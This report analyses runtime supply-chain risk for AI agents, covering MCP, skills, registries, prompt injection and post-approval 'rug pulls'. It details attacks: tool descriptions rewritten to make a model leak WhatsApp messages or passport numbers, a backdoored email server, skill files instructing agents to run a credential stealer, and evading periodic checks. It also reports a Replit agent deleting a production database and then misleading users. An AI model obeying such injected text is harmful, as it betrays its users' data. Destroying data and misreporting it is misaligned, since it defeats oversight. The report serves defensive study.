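# Runtime supply-chain risk in AI agents: assuring and monitoring components that change during operation

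## How agents obtain components while they run

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human direction at each step. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot look up an air fare or pay for one on its own, so a surrounding program runs tools for it. The program gives the model descriptions of the available tools, the model writes a request to use one, and the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit. Everything the model can read at a given moment is called its context.

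Much of that context comes from people other than the agent's developer. A component is anything outside the agent's own code that shapes what it does, such as a tool, a model, a data source, an instruction file or another agent. An agent's runtime supply chain is the set of components it obtains or depends on while operating, plus the parties that provide them.

### One task and its suppliers

Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a trip to a three-day conference in Lisbon, within the company's travel rules.

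The agent's program first collects tool definitions. Each definition gives the model a tool's name, a natural-language description of what it does and the input format for calling it. In this case the definitions come from a travel-booking company, a payment service and the supplier of the office calendar. The program also reads an instruction file that the employer maintains and a one-line description of each skill (a packaged set of written instructions) on the employee's machine. It then sends all of this to the model with the request. The model is also a component, because it typically runs on another company's computers, and its provider can adjust or replace it without any action by the agent's developer.

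The model calls the calendar tool to check the dates, and the reply includes colleagues' meeting notes. One of the skills covers business travel, so the agent loads its full text, which contains rules on fare classes and a list of preferred hotels. A flight search returns fares and conditions in the airlines' wording. A web search for hotels returns pages by hotel owners, reviewers and advertisers. The conference programme is a PDF file, so the agent writes a script to read it. The script needs a package (a ready-made bundle of code) that is missing from the machine, so the agent downloads it from a public registry, along with several others it depends on. The agent asks a second agent, which a hotel chain operates, for a room and gets an offer back. Then it calls the booking and payment tools and writes the itinerary into the calendar.

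By this point, at least ten outside parties have added text or code to a task that takes a few minutes, and the employee knowingly chose perhaps three of them.

### The Model Context Protocol

Most agents discover and call external tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a service. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted it since December 2025.

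The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation describes three participants: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It creates one client for each server, and the client handles the messages. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through MCP, and it can run locally or remotely. The host starts a local server on the user's own computer and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the channels programs use to pass text to each other. Users can inspect the local copy of the server's code, although a launch command that names no version may fetch a newer release. A remote server runs on its operator's computers and typically serves many clients, which connect over the web. Its users can see only the responses it returns.

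The Model Context Protocol's message sequence changed in July 2026. Until then, a client opened each connection with a handshake, in which client and server agreed on a protocol version and stated their capabilities, and a session could link later messages. The revision removed both the handshake and sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities. A client can optionally send a `server/discover` request first to learn what the server supports. According to the announcement of the revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), any copy of a server can now answer any request, so operators can add machines as demand grows. Two calls within one task may therefore reach different machines, which may run different versions of the code during a staged update.

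To find out which tools exist, the client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list of definitions. One for the flight search might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_flights",
  "description": "Find flights between two airports on a given date.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": { "type": "string" },
      "to": { "type": "string" },
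      "date": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["from", "to", "date"]
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page covering this exchange, also allows a tool definition to include a display title, icons, an output format, and annotations about the tool's behaviour. Clients must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The description is ordinary prose, which the server operator can word as it chooses. The host combines the definitions from all connected servers and makes them available to the model, so the model receives the travel company's wording together with the payment service's.

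When the model selects a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, here two airports and a date. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which can contain text, images, audio, structured data or links to further material. The host adds this result to the model's context. If the server needs more input, such as confirmation of the price, it can return an interim result requesting it, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. Errors also come back as text, such as "departure date must be in the future", so the model can correct the call and try again. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the application show the inputs before sending them. Whether anyone reviews the calls therefore depends on the application's design.

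The specification allows a server's list of tools to change at any time. It also lets the list vary with the caller's credentials, so an administrator and an ordinary user may see different tools on the same server. Legitimate reasons for changing the list are common. In an example from the Model Context Protocol project's Python development kit, calling one tool causes the server to add a reporting tool while it is running.

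Clients can learn of changes through notices from servers that list this feature among their capabilities. To receive notices, a client opens a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request that names the kinds it wants. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) prohibits the server from sending any other kinds. The server acknowledges the subscription and sends a `notifications/tools/list_changed` message when its tools change. The client then requests the list again. The message does not include details of what changed, so the client has to compare the new list with a saved copy of the old one to find out.

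Expiry times give the client another way to keep its tool list current. Every tool list comes with a time, in milliseconds, for which the client may treat it as fresh. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) is five minutes. After that, the client should fetch the list again when it next needs it. The expiry time is a hint, and a server may change its tools sooner.

These arrangements are meant to keep honest parties synchronized. The protocol recommends that servers send the notice and lets clients choose whether to subscribe. The notice covers only changes to the list. If the operator of a remote server rewrites the code behind `search_flights` without changing its definition, the protocol does not notify the client.

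Tool definitions, results and error messages enter the same context as the user's request, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, the model wrongly treats text in material the agent reads as an instruction. A hotel review, for example, might tell AI assistants to book that hotel whatever the budget. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model receives everything as one sequence of text and has to infer from wording and position which parts are instructions it should follow. Developers train models to disregard instructions from the wrong source, which makes the attack succeed less often but does not rule it out. Any component that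 supplies text can carry an injection, including a tool definition that its operator changed after someone approved it.

### Skills, plugins, marketplaces and other agents

A skill is a packaged set of written instructions that an agent loads to perform a kind of task, and the model is supposed to follow them. Agent Skills describes an open format in which a skill is a folder with one required file, `SKILL.md`, which holds a name, a description and the instructions. The folder may also contain programs, templates and reference documents. At startup the agent reads only the names and descriptions of its skills. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions into context, and while following them it may run the bundled programs or open the other files. An agent can therefore keep many skills available while using little context, and most of a skill's contents enter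 the context only during a task.

Anthropic devised the Agent Skills format and released it as an open standard in December 2025. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, liked how short the specification was but found it "quite heavily under-specified", with one field that applications can fill with any extra properties.

A plugin is an installable bundle of skills, tool connections and code for an agent. For example, ClawHub's *RADAAR* page offers a social-media plugin for the agent OpenClaw that adds 94 tools and forwards every call to the vendor's own MCP server. The installed forwarding code is a fixed version, but what the tools do depends on the server, which the vendor controls.

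Agents or their users can obtain tools, skills and plugins from a catalogue, called a registry or marketplace, such as ClawHub or the official MCP registry of servers. Software companies also run catalogues, such as Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, where a single command installs a skill. The command on its front page specifies a code repository and its owner, but not a version.

These packages are becoming less distinct. Since 24 November 2026, MCP servers have been able to supply Claude with skills as well as tools, in a public beta that is on by default for most individual paying customers. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) presents this as an advantage because the skills update with the server and users don't have to install them separately. For a security reviewer, this means a supplier can change the instructions an agent follows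 without the user doing anything.

Agents also obtain help from other agents. The best-known standard for this is Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. An agent publishes a machine-readable "agent card" that lists what it can do and where to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives messages and results. To the caller this resembles a tool call, but the hotel chain's agent in the Lisbon example runs on its own model, with its own tools and suppliers, and the employee's agent cannot see any of them.

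### How widely agents use MCP and skills

Programmers build MCP clients and servers with code libraries called software development kits. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Soria Parra and Delimarsky are lead maintainers of MCP, but the counts come from public package registries. Downloads measure use only loosely, because automated systems download the same package again each time they rebuild a program.

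Calls are a closer measure of what agents do. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August 2026 were at 98 times their January level and had more than doubled within a month. This figure covers only one company's product and comes from the organization that oversees the protocol.

*MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, from the outside tracker AgentMarketIndex, counted 78,140 listings on 5 December 2026, almost all from the official registry. It found download figures for only 24,806 of them, which together had about 99 million installs in 30 days. Ten listings accounted for about 64 million of those installs (65%). The tracker treats adoption of the 53,334 listings without download figures as unknown, since no registry publishes their usage. A reviewer could plausibly examine the ten most popular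 packages line by line, but nobody could do that for the whole catalogue. An agent that searches the catalogue for an unusual tool will find servers that few people have examined.

No comparable public total exists for skills. The nearest evidence is how many agents support them. Vercel's directory offers its skills for more than fifteen agents, including Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini.

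### The ordinary software supply chain

Software developers faced a version of this problem long before agents. A typical program relies on packages written by other people, called dependencies, which have dependencies of their own, so a project that names twenty packages may install several hundred. Most of the vocabulary for securing agents comes from the defences developers created to secure these dependencies.

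Each release of a package has a version label, such as 2.4.1. By a common convention, the first number rises when a release breaks compatibility, the second when it adds features, and the third when it fixes faults. Projects often accept a range of versions, for example any version from 2.4.0 up to but excluding 3.0.0. This brings in fixes automatically, but two installations a week apart can produce different code. Even the same version can refer to different code over time, because some registries rely on publishers not to change the contents of an existing version, while others forbid it.

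A cryptographic hash is a short value, computed from a file of any length, that identifies the file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives an entirely different one. The best known way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash is to try on the order of 2²⁵⁶ candidates, which no computer could do. Anyone who recorded a file's hash during review can therefore check later that the file is identical. A match does not show that the file is safe, because the reviewer may have missed something harmful.

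A publisher signs a file by using a private key to compute a digital signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. The check doesn't show whether the publisher has good intentions, and a thief who has the private key can also produce signatures that pass it.

A lockfile is a project file that records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, usually with a hash for each. An installer that follows the lockfile fetches those versions and stops if the contents do not match the recorded hashes. Updates appear as edits to the lockfile, which a colleague can review.

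A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a system. The two common formats for software are SPDX and CycloneDX. When someone discovers a flaw in a popular package, an organisation can use the list to find where it runs that package. After a severe flaw came to light in December 2021 in Log4j, a logging package embedded deep in many Java programs, organisations without an inventory spent weeks finding out where they were running it.

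None of this establishes that a finished program matches its published source code. In 2020 SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, shipped validly signed updates that contained a back door. Intruders had altered the code during the build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. Build provenance is a verifiable record of that process, showing which source a file came from, which system built it and how. The main framework for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google proposed in 2021 and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains. Its build level 1 requires a provenance record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record, which makes forgery harder. Level 3 also requires that service to isolate builds from one another and to keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps, so that even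 the project's developers cannot easily falsify the record.

All of these methods work on a finished file, but the operator of a remote MCP server never provides one. The agent receives only tool definitions and results, and the definition format has no field for a version number or a hash.

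## What counts as a runtime supply-chain risk

A runtime supply-chain risk is the possibility that an agent does harm because of a component it obtained or relied on while operating. The component may be malicious, faulty, or just different from what the people responsible for the agent had reason to expect. Most doubtful cases can be settled by imagining the same situation with a component that does what those people expected. If the harm would not occur, it came through the runtime supply chain.

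This definition requires neither an attacker nor a change. A tool that was already dangerous when someone approved it counts as much as one that became dangerous later.

### Neighbouring problems

In a build-time compromise, someone tampers with software before its release, as the SolarWinds intruders did, and a reviewer could have examined the finished file before the agent started. A runtime risk reaches the agent after any such review. The same attack can be a build-time compromise for one organization and a runtime risk for another. If an intruder poisons the PDF-reading package from the Lisbon example while its publisher is building it, the publisher has suffered a build-time compromise. The employer, whose agent downloads the package halfway through a task, has a runtime supply-chain problem, because nobody there could have reviewed a package the agent had not yet chosen.

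Prompt injection is a method of attack, and the supply chain is a route by which attacks and mistakes reach an agent. Prompt injection often arrives through the supply chain, but either problem can occur without the other. If a stranger persuades an employee to paste hostile instructions into a request, the attack is prompt injection even though the stranger supplied no component. A booking tool that works as described but also copies every passport number to a third party is a supply-chain problem that involves no prompt injection.

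In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorts threats by the part of the system they attack and how long they take to unfold. Chu objects to sorting them by method because one label can cover attacks that need defences in different places. Chu's classification is more useful for supply-chain questions because the defender needs to know who provided a component and when anyone could have checked it.

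The model's own misbehaviour is harder to separate from supply-chain risk. In a slide deck, *Agentic Security* (2026), John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads work on agent security at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a coding agent from the company Replit that invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. In this account no outside tool or text prompted the deletion, so replacing any of them would not have prevented it. But the model is itself a component. As a working rule, this report treats errors by the model version the operator tested as misbehaviour, and harm from a version the provider substituted later as supply-chain risk. This is more lenient than the rule for tools, whose faults count even when nobody has altered them. Models are treated differently because a definition that included all their errors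 of judgement would cover nearly everything an agent does wrong, and checking suppliers would do little about most of it.

### The environment as a supplier

*SOK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to describe runtime supply-chain risk. The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey that organizes existing research. The paper contrasts what it calls the static supply chain of ordinary software with the dynamic supply chain of agents.

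| | Static supply chain | Dynamic supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| When the parts are settled | At build or deployment | While the model is working |
| What the parts are | Libraries and compiled programs | Retrieved data, web services and tools |
| Shape | One direction, no loops | Loops, because an agent's output can return as input |
| What attackers exploit | Flaws in code | The meaning of text |
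| Who supplies the parts | A verified vendor | Whatever sources the agent consults |

The static column makes ordinary software look better controlled than it is. Projects that accept a range of versions can also receive code that nobody has looked at, and public registries accept packages from strangers. Agents therefore differ from ordinary software only by degree in timing and suppliers. They differ more in how components are chosen and what those components can do. A package installer follows fixed rules to turn a name and a version range into a file, and it does not follow instructions in the package's description. An agent picks a tool by judging which description best suits the task, and that description can influence what the agent does next.

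Yang and colleagues divide the dynamic supply chain in two. The data chain carries what an agent reads, whether the text lasts for one session or is stored in memory for later ones. The tool chain determines what the agent can do, through discovery (choosing a tool), implementation (loading its code) and invocation (calling it). Their example shows how the data chain can lead to the tool chain. An agent booking a trip to Berlin searches for hotels and finds a blog post saying that one hotel gives a corporate discount through an outside service. The agent then downloads and runs a code library that the post recommends, so a stranger's post has put code on the company's machine without anyone breaking in.

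A man-in-the-environment adversary places material in a wiki, forum, code repository or tool registry, where it has no effect until an agent retrieves it. This in effect makes the adversary one of the agent's suppliers, even though the adversary does not touch the model, the developer's instructions or the computers that run the agent. The name plays on the man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts messages between two honest parties. Encryption and identity checks defeat most interception, but they do not stop a man-in-the-environment attack, because the agent has reached the real website and received exactly what its owner published.

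A hotel reviewer is loosely a supplier, because the agent relies on the review much as a program relies on a library. But the reviewer has no contract with the employer and may not know that agents exist, so the employer can't use the usual remedies of vetting suppliers and holding them to terms. A more serious limitation is that the man-in-the-environment model assumes the supplier always means harm. It leaves out honest suppliers who make mistakes, although the agent's user may lose just as much.

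### OWASP's category ASI04

In December 2025 OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, published a similar list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors. The fourth entry, ASI04, is "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". These arise when third parties provide agents, tools and related artefacts that "may be malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit" (quoted in Cox, 2026). The entry covers components such as models, tools, plug-ins, datasets, other agents, registries and update channels. OWASP's earlier list for language models also had a supply-chain entry, but it concentrated on static dependencies, whereas the focus of the new one is that agents assemble their capabilities while running.

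OWASP's definition is close to the one used here, but it leaves out honest mistakes because it requires that someone has planted, taken over or altered a component. It also covers the tools developers use before an agent runs, which the definition used here does not. A working draft of the entry, *Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, includes compromised code-editor extensions and package registries among its examples.

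The boundaries between ASI04 and the other nine entries are less clear. The draft separates ASI04 from tool misuse (ASI02) by asking whether the tool was already poisoned or impersonated before the agent used it, but OWASP has placed one incident in both categories. In 2025 an attacker slipped an instruction to wipe users' systems into the code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly released it in an update. The instruction did not work as intended. The draft uses this incident to illustrate ASI04, while the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), lists it under ASI02.

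The announcement's example for ASI04 is an exploit of GitHub's MCP server, and OWASP's accounts of it also differ. According to the draft, a malicious tool hid instructions in its metadata. Sotiropoulos describes a tool whose output suggested further actions to the agent. In the demonstration itself, which Invariant Labs published in May 2025, the agent used GitHub's unaltered server to read an issue (a public comment thread) that contained the instructions. By the draft's own test, the attacker had poisoned the data rather than the tool.

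The blog post *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) found scenarios about software packages in all ten entries of the list. Two careful people could therefore file the same event under different entries, so the list is better as a set of prompts for reviewers than as a way to count incidents. It draws on known incidents and expert opinion, and its ranking is not based on measured frequencies.

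### Five hard cases

Suppose a hotel's web page wrongly lists it as 300 metres from the conference centre, and the agent books a room there. An accurate page would have prevented the mistake, so this is a runtime supply-chain risk, though a mild one. A human assistant could have made the same mistake. A hash or signature wouldn't help, because the page is exactly what the hotel published, but checking a map would. If somebody planted the error, Yang and colleagues would count it as an attack on the data chain, and OWASP would probably file it under memory and context poisoning (ASI06), its entry for false knowledge.

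The page might also contain hidden text instructing AI assistants to send the traveller's calendar to an outside address. This is the standard man-in-the-environment attack, and it is both prompt injection and a supply-chain risk. OWASP's closest entry is agent goal hijack (ASI01). A model that never mistook web text for a command would ignore the hidden instruction but still book the badly placed hotel, so it is useful to distinguish false facts from hidden instructions even when both are on the same page.

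A model provider can replace a hosted model with a newer version while keeping the name the agent's program requests. The agent's code, tools and instructions stay the same, but the employer's test results are for a model the agent no longer uses. If the new version causes harm that the old one would not have, the case counts as a runtime supply-chain risk, even if nobody intended harm. Most such updates are probably improvements, but a model that is better on average can still break a particular agent, for instance by following a vaguely worded spending rule more loosely.

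A legitimate tool update can cost more than many attacks. Suppose the payment service changes its amount field from cents to euros. The employer's instruction file still tells the agent to send cents, so for a €189 fare the agent sends 18900 and the service charges €18,900. The update comes from the right company, has a valid signature, and contains no text meant to manipulate anyone. OWASP's wording does not cover this case, but the definition here does. Ordinary software has had similar failures without an attack. *package security problems for ai agents* describes how thousands of builds broke within hours in 2016 after the removal of a small package called left-pad from the npm registry.

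The last case has no outside supplier. Some agents write their own skills, save them and load them in later tasks. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) includes this case in its threat model, alongside malicious registry publishers and prompt injection. An agent that registers a bad skill through its own error, or under the influence of hostile input, is not a malicious actor in the usual sense but is "operationally indistinguishable from one". That seems right once the skill has been saved, because a later task then depends on instructions that nobody reviewed and that may contain material copied from a web page weeks earlier. A script that the agent writes, runs once and discards is better treated as the model's own behaviour.

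### Whether earlier assurance carries over

Assurance means justified confidence, resting on evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement. The central argument about agents is that confidence gained before deployment does not automatically last:

1. Assurance before deployment concerns a fixed set of parts, in the versions that someone examined.
2. What an agent does also depends on parts it acquires later.
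3. Nobody can list and examine all of those parts beforehand.
4. Therefore the earlier assurance does not by itself carry over to the agent in operation.

The argument concludes only that someone has to explain why early tests, which may still be good evidence, apply to an agent whose components have changed. The survey *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) adds that a component's being harmless at installation is not enough reason to trust it later. It found little systematic evaluation of updates or of how components behave after installation. However, each of the argument's premises has met a reasonable objection.

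One objection to the first premise is that an operator can assure limits on an agent's actions instead of assuring its components. If a program outside the model refuses any payment above €1,500, the refusal should hold whatever the agent has read or downloaded. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) take this approach in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned model needs limits on its authority, because authority belongs to the deployment, not the model. In their design, a separate service checks each action before it takes effect and refuses any that the policy does not permit. Both work at Aurite AI, which is running the system in private pilots. Their paper describes the system's design and costs but does not measure outcomes.

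Limits reduce how much the later parts matter, but the agent still depends on them. Oswal and Cadeddu themselves acknowledge that checks on identity and permission would work perfectly on an agent whose dependency "was replaced yesterday with a compromised version". An agent can also do harm within its limits, by booking a bad hotel under budget or putting confidential notes in an email it is allowed to send. And the limit may rest on an assumption about a component. Suppose the employer wrote the €1,500 cap as 150,000 cents. After the payment service's change of units, the agent's request for 18900 passes, and the employer pays €18,900.

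The objection to the second premise is that it describes nothing new. Web browsers routinely run code from sites their developers have never seen, and many programs update themselves without user approval. People still consider browser testing worthwhile. Browser makers focus on enforcing a boundary between sites. The browser tracks which site each script came from and, by default, stops it from reading another site's data. Self-updating programs usually accept only files signed by one known publisher.

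These precedents show that people can tolerate parts they have not examined when a dependable boundary surrounds them. That boundary is weaker in agents, because text from a hotel enters the same context the model uses when it acts on the calendar, and can affect what it does there. The single-publisher arrangement does not transfer easily to agents either, because one task may involve ten suppliers, some of which send no file to sign.

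On the third premise, an organisation can close the set of components by approving a list and blocking everything else. Velida's *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* describes an agent built nearly this way. It answers questions about personal health data using 12 tools fixed in its code, and its packages are set to exact versions. But the agent still fetches its main instructions from a cloud configuration service when it starts. Velida points out that someone could edit those instructions directly in the service, which would change the agent's behaviour after its next restart and leave no trace in the code's history. The agent also relies on live data and on a model hosted by another company.

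An approved list controls which components an agent may use, but the contents of those components can still change. The operator could partly address this by recording a hash of the instructions and running a fixed copy of an open model. If the agent also had no web access and used only internal data, its components would be nearly fixed, and much of its earlier assurance would still apply.

Tool lists, tight permissions and human review make agents less useful for the open-ended tasks people most want them to do. The Lisbon agent, for example, could not have written its PDF script without a package that nobody had put on a list. Cox thinks these controls defeat the purpose of having an agent because they leave "just another software workflow". That is too strong, since Velida's agent still decides which of its 12 tools to call, in what order and with what inputs.

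### New methods or established ones

People who accept the argument still disagree about how much new security work it calls for. *package security problems for ai agents* argues for adapting existing security measures. It presents most of OWASP's scenarios as familiar problems, such as names one letter away from a popular package, hijacked publisher accounts, and scripts that run during installation. Its main example is OpenClaw, the agent whose skills and plugins ClawHub distributes. Between February and early April 2026, OpenClaw collected 238 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Several were faults that developers of package managers had learned to avoid years before, such as unpacking an archive without checking that its files stay inside the intended folder. The post concedes that agents differ in treating package descriptions as instructions and in installing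 and running things before a person has had time to notice a problem.

On the other side, *Agentic AI and the Software Supply Chain* argues that traditional tools cannot handle dependencies that change during execution. It proposes a "context bill of materials" to track the dependencies an agent acquires while running. Yang and colleagues want software that labels untrusted text and tracks its influence on the model's reasoning, so that an agent needs approval to send an email if such text has shaped its plan. They argue that signatures and approved lists are not enough, since a manipulated agent can do damage with a genuine tool.

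Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no defence against attacks that build up over several sessions and target the wider tool ecosystem. Chu classified all the papers alone. The review also left out most industry reports, so the finding applies more to published research than to what companies run.

The two camps differ less than their language suggests. A context bill of materials adds new entries to an established kind of inventory, and *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) likewise asks for existing bills of materials to cover models, prompts and tools found at runtime. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) adapts the Dolev–Yao attacker model, which researchers have used since the 1980s to analyse security protocols. OWASP's draft tells organisations to put the classical measures in place before adding agent-specific ones.

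The best measurements bearing on the dispute come from *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The university researchers examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 for flaws that developers had left by accident. Of the skills whose dependencies they could check, 49.6% used a package version with a known vulnerability. An ordinary scanner would flag all of these skills, but text supplied by an agent could reach the vulnerable code in only 3.0% of them. Flaws in the skills' own code were rarer but more serious. The researchers confirmed 315 skills in which an agent's input could run as a command, and 21 of the 22 such flaws they tested in an isolated environment were exploitable.

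Li and colleagues then ran 200 flagged skills with a live agent and planted instructions in the content it processed. The agent executed the planted command with 48.5% of these skills, a figure that doesn't extend to ClawHub as a whole because all of them had already been flagged. The command reached a flaw in the skill in only 5.0% of cases. Almost all the rest ran in the agent's own shell, the program that carries out typed commands, before the skill had started. Even a perfect review of every skill would have missed these, because they need no flaw in the skill, and this supports studying the running agent as a whole. However, Li and colleagues recommend an old remedy, which is to stop passing a skill's inputs through a shell so that data cannot turn into commands.

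## Components that change after approval

A supplier can change a component after it has been checked and before an agent uses it. Programmers have long known this weakness as "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a program confirms that a file is safe to open, an attacker swaps the file, and the program opens the replacement. That gap lasts a fraction of a second, whereas weeks can pass between the approval of an MCP server and an agent's next call to it.

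A change after approval is any change to a component after someone has reviewed or trusted it. Security researchers call a malicious one a rug pull.

### From approval to detection

Suppose the employer in the Lisbon example approves the travel company's MCP server on 1 June and plans to re-examine it at the start of each month.

| Time | Event | What the employer can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | A reviewer reads the tool definitions, tries a flight search and approves the server | The definitions and the test results |
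| 9 June, 14:00 | The operator adds a sentence to the description of `search_flights`, asking for the traveller's passport number | Nothing |
| 9 June, 14:20 | An agent's client fetches the tool list again, and the model sends a passport number with its next search | A normal call to an approved tool |
| 1 July | The reviewer compares the definitions with the copy from June and finds the new sentence | The change, but not when it happened |
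| 2 July | The employer disconnects the server | A month of calls to investigate |

The exposure lasts about 23 days, from the first call after the change until the employer disconnects the server. During that time, the logs would contain little out of the ordinary, because the agent is using an approved tool for its approved purpose. DZone reports that Microsoft's security team made this point about altered tool definitions in June 2026. Each call stays within normal limits, so no alert goes off.

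The employer can shorten the exposure by checking more often. If checks are T days apart and the next check always finds the change, a change made at a random moment goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average and T days at worst. An agent that calls the tool 40 times a day would make, on average, about 600 calls to the altered version under monthly checks, 140 under weekly checks and 20 under daily ones. If each check has a probability p < 1 of noticing the change, the average delay rises to T(1/p − 1/2) days. For weekly checks, that is 10.5 days when p is 0.5, compared with 3.5 days when every check finds the change.

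These averages understate the employer's risk if the operator is hostile. An operator who knows the schedule can make the change an hour after a check and undo it before the next. The server can also keep showing the reviewer the approved definition while giving agents the new one, because MCP lets the tool list vary with the caller's credentials. And a single call may do all the damage, for example by handing over a password.

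A program can check a tool every time the agent uses it. *ProbeID* (2026) tested such a check on 16 benchmark tasks with a simulated rug pull. A call counted as corrupted if it gave the agent a value that the genuine server would not have returned. The share of corrupted calls was 6.3% without the check (93 of 1,476) and 1.7% with it (20 of 1,159).

Checking more often does not help if the check doesn't cover the part that changed, because p is then zero. The change may be in the tool definition, in the code behind an unchanged definition, in material that a skill fetches from a link, or in the ownership of the repository or domain that supplies the component. Attackers or researchers have used each of these four kinds of change.

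### Changes to the tool definition

Invariant Labs, a Swiss security company, described rug pulls in MCP in April 2025 and demonstrated one against WhatsApp the same month. The user had connected two MCP servers. One gave the agent access to the user's WhatsApp messages, and the other, run by the attacker, offered a tool for looking up a fact of the day. On its first launch, the attacker's server supplied a harmless definition, which the user approved. On a later launch, it supplied a description that told the model to send the user's past messages to the attacker's number whenever it used WhatsApp.

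The agent didn't have to call the trivia tool, because having the tool's definition in the model's context was enough to change how the model used the WhatsApp server. The theft took the form of an ordinary WhatsApp message from the user's own account. The application asked the user to confirm the message, but most of the text was outside the visible part of the box. A review of the WhatsApp server would have found nothing, since nobody had altered it.

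DZone also counts Invariant's GitHub exploit as a rug pull, although no tool changed in that demonstration.

MCP does not require clients to ask for approval again when a definition changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, states that current clients do not alert users to such changes either. It also warns of gradual drift, in which an operator turns a harmless tool malicious through edits that are each too small to raise an alarm. A client could miss this drift if it compares each definition only with the previous one. Comparing each new definition with the approved copy would show the accumulated difference.

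Attacks of this kind may still be rare outside demonstrations. PolicyLayer, which sells security for MCP, searched for a confirmed rug pull against a production MCP system with named victims and had not found one by April 2026. This is weak evidence that there were none, because companies may not notice or disclose such attacks.

### New code behind the same definition

The best-known real rug pull in MCP changed a server's code without changing its tool definitions. In September 2025 the company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the service Postmark. Its publisher had copied code from Postmark's own MCP server but had no connection with Postmark. Fifteen earlier versions worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an outside address. The agent still called the same tool with the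 same inputs and received correct confirmation that the message had been sent.

Any installation whose launch command didn't specify a version could pick up the new code the next time it started, while one pinned to an earlier version would have been unaffected. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, based on roughly 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth of them represented active users, so the figure is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The publisher later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove copies already installed.

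The postmark-mcp code ran on users' own machines, so anyone could compare version 1.0.16 with 1.0.15 and find the added line. Users of a remote server have no copies of its code to compare.

Skills can change behind the same listing too. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a criminal campaign in July 2026. On 2 July someone registered a lookalike domain and copied the entire repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. Vercel's directory showed the first installs of the copied skills on 5 July, when they still matched the originals. On 11 July the attacker added the same installation document in seven places, instructing agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker.

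The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task. An agent opened the new document only if it needed to install or start Paperclip, and some skills led to the document only through another skill. A person who read just the main file would have seen no command to run anything.

Zenity noticed the skills late on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report, so the malicious version had been available for about three weeks. The same attacker also published the credential stealer twice as a package on PyPI, Python's main package registry. Outsiders spotted the first package in under two hours and the second within one hour. They were probably faster because each PyPI release is a new file that security tools can inspect, whereas Vercel's listing pointed to a repository and stayed the same when the files there changed.

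The directory's counters for these skills totalled more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity cautions that this is not a count of people, because it combines the counts for separate skills, and does not know how many victims there were. Anyone who installed a skill between 5 and 10 July got clean setup instructions and kept them unless they updated. Those early installs still helped the attacker. On 11 July the family was eighth on the directory's trending list, so later users relied on a reputation that an earlier version had earned.

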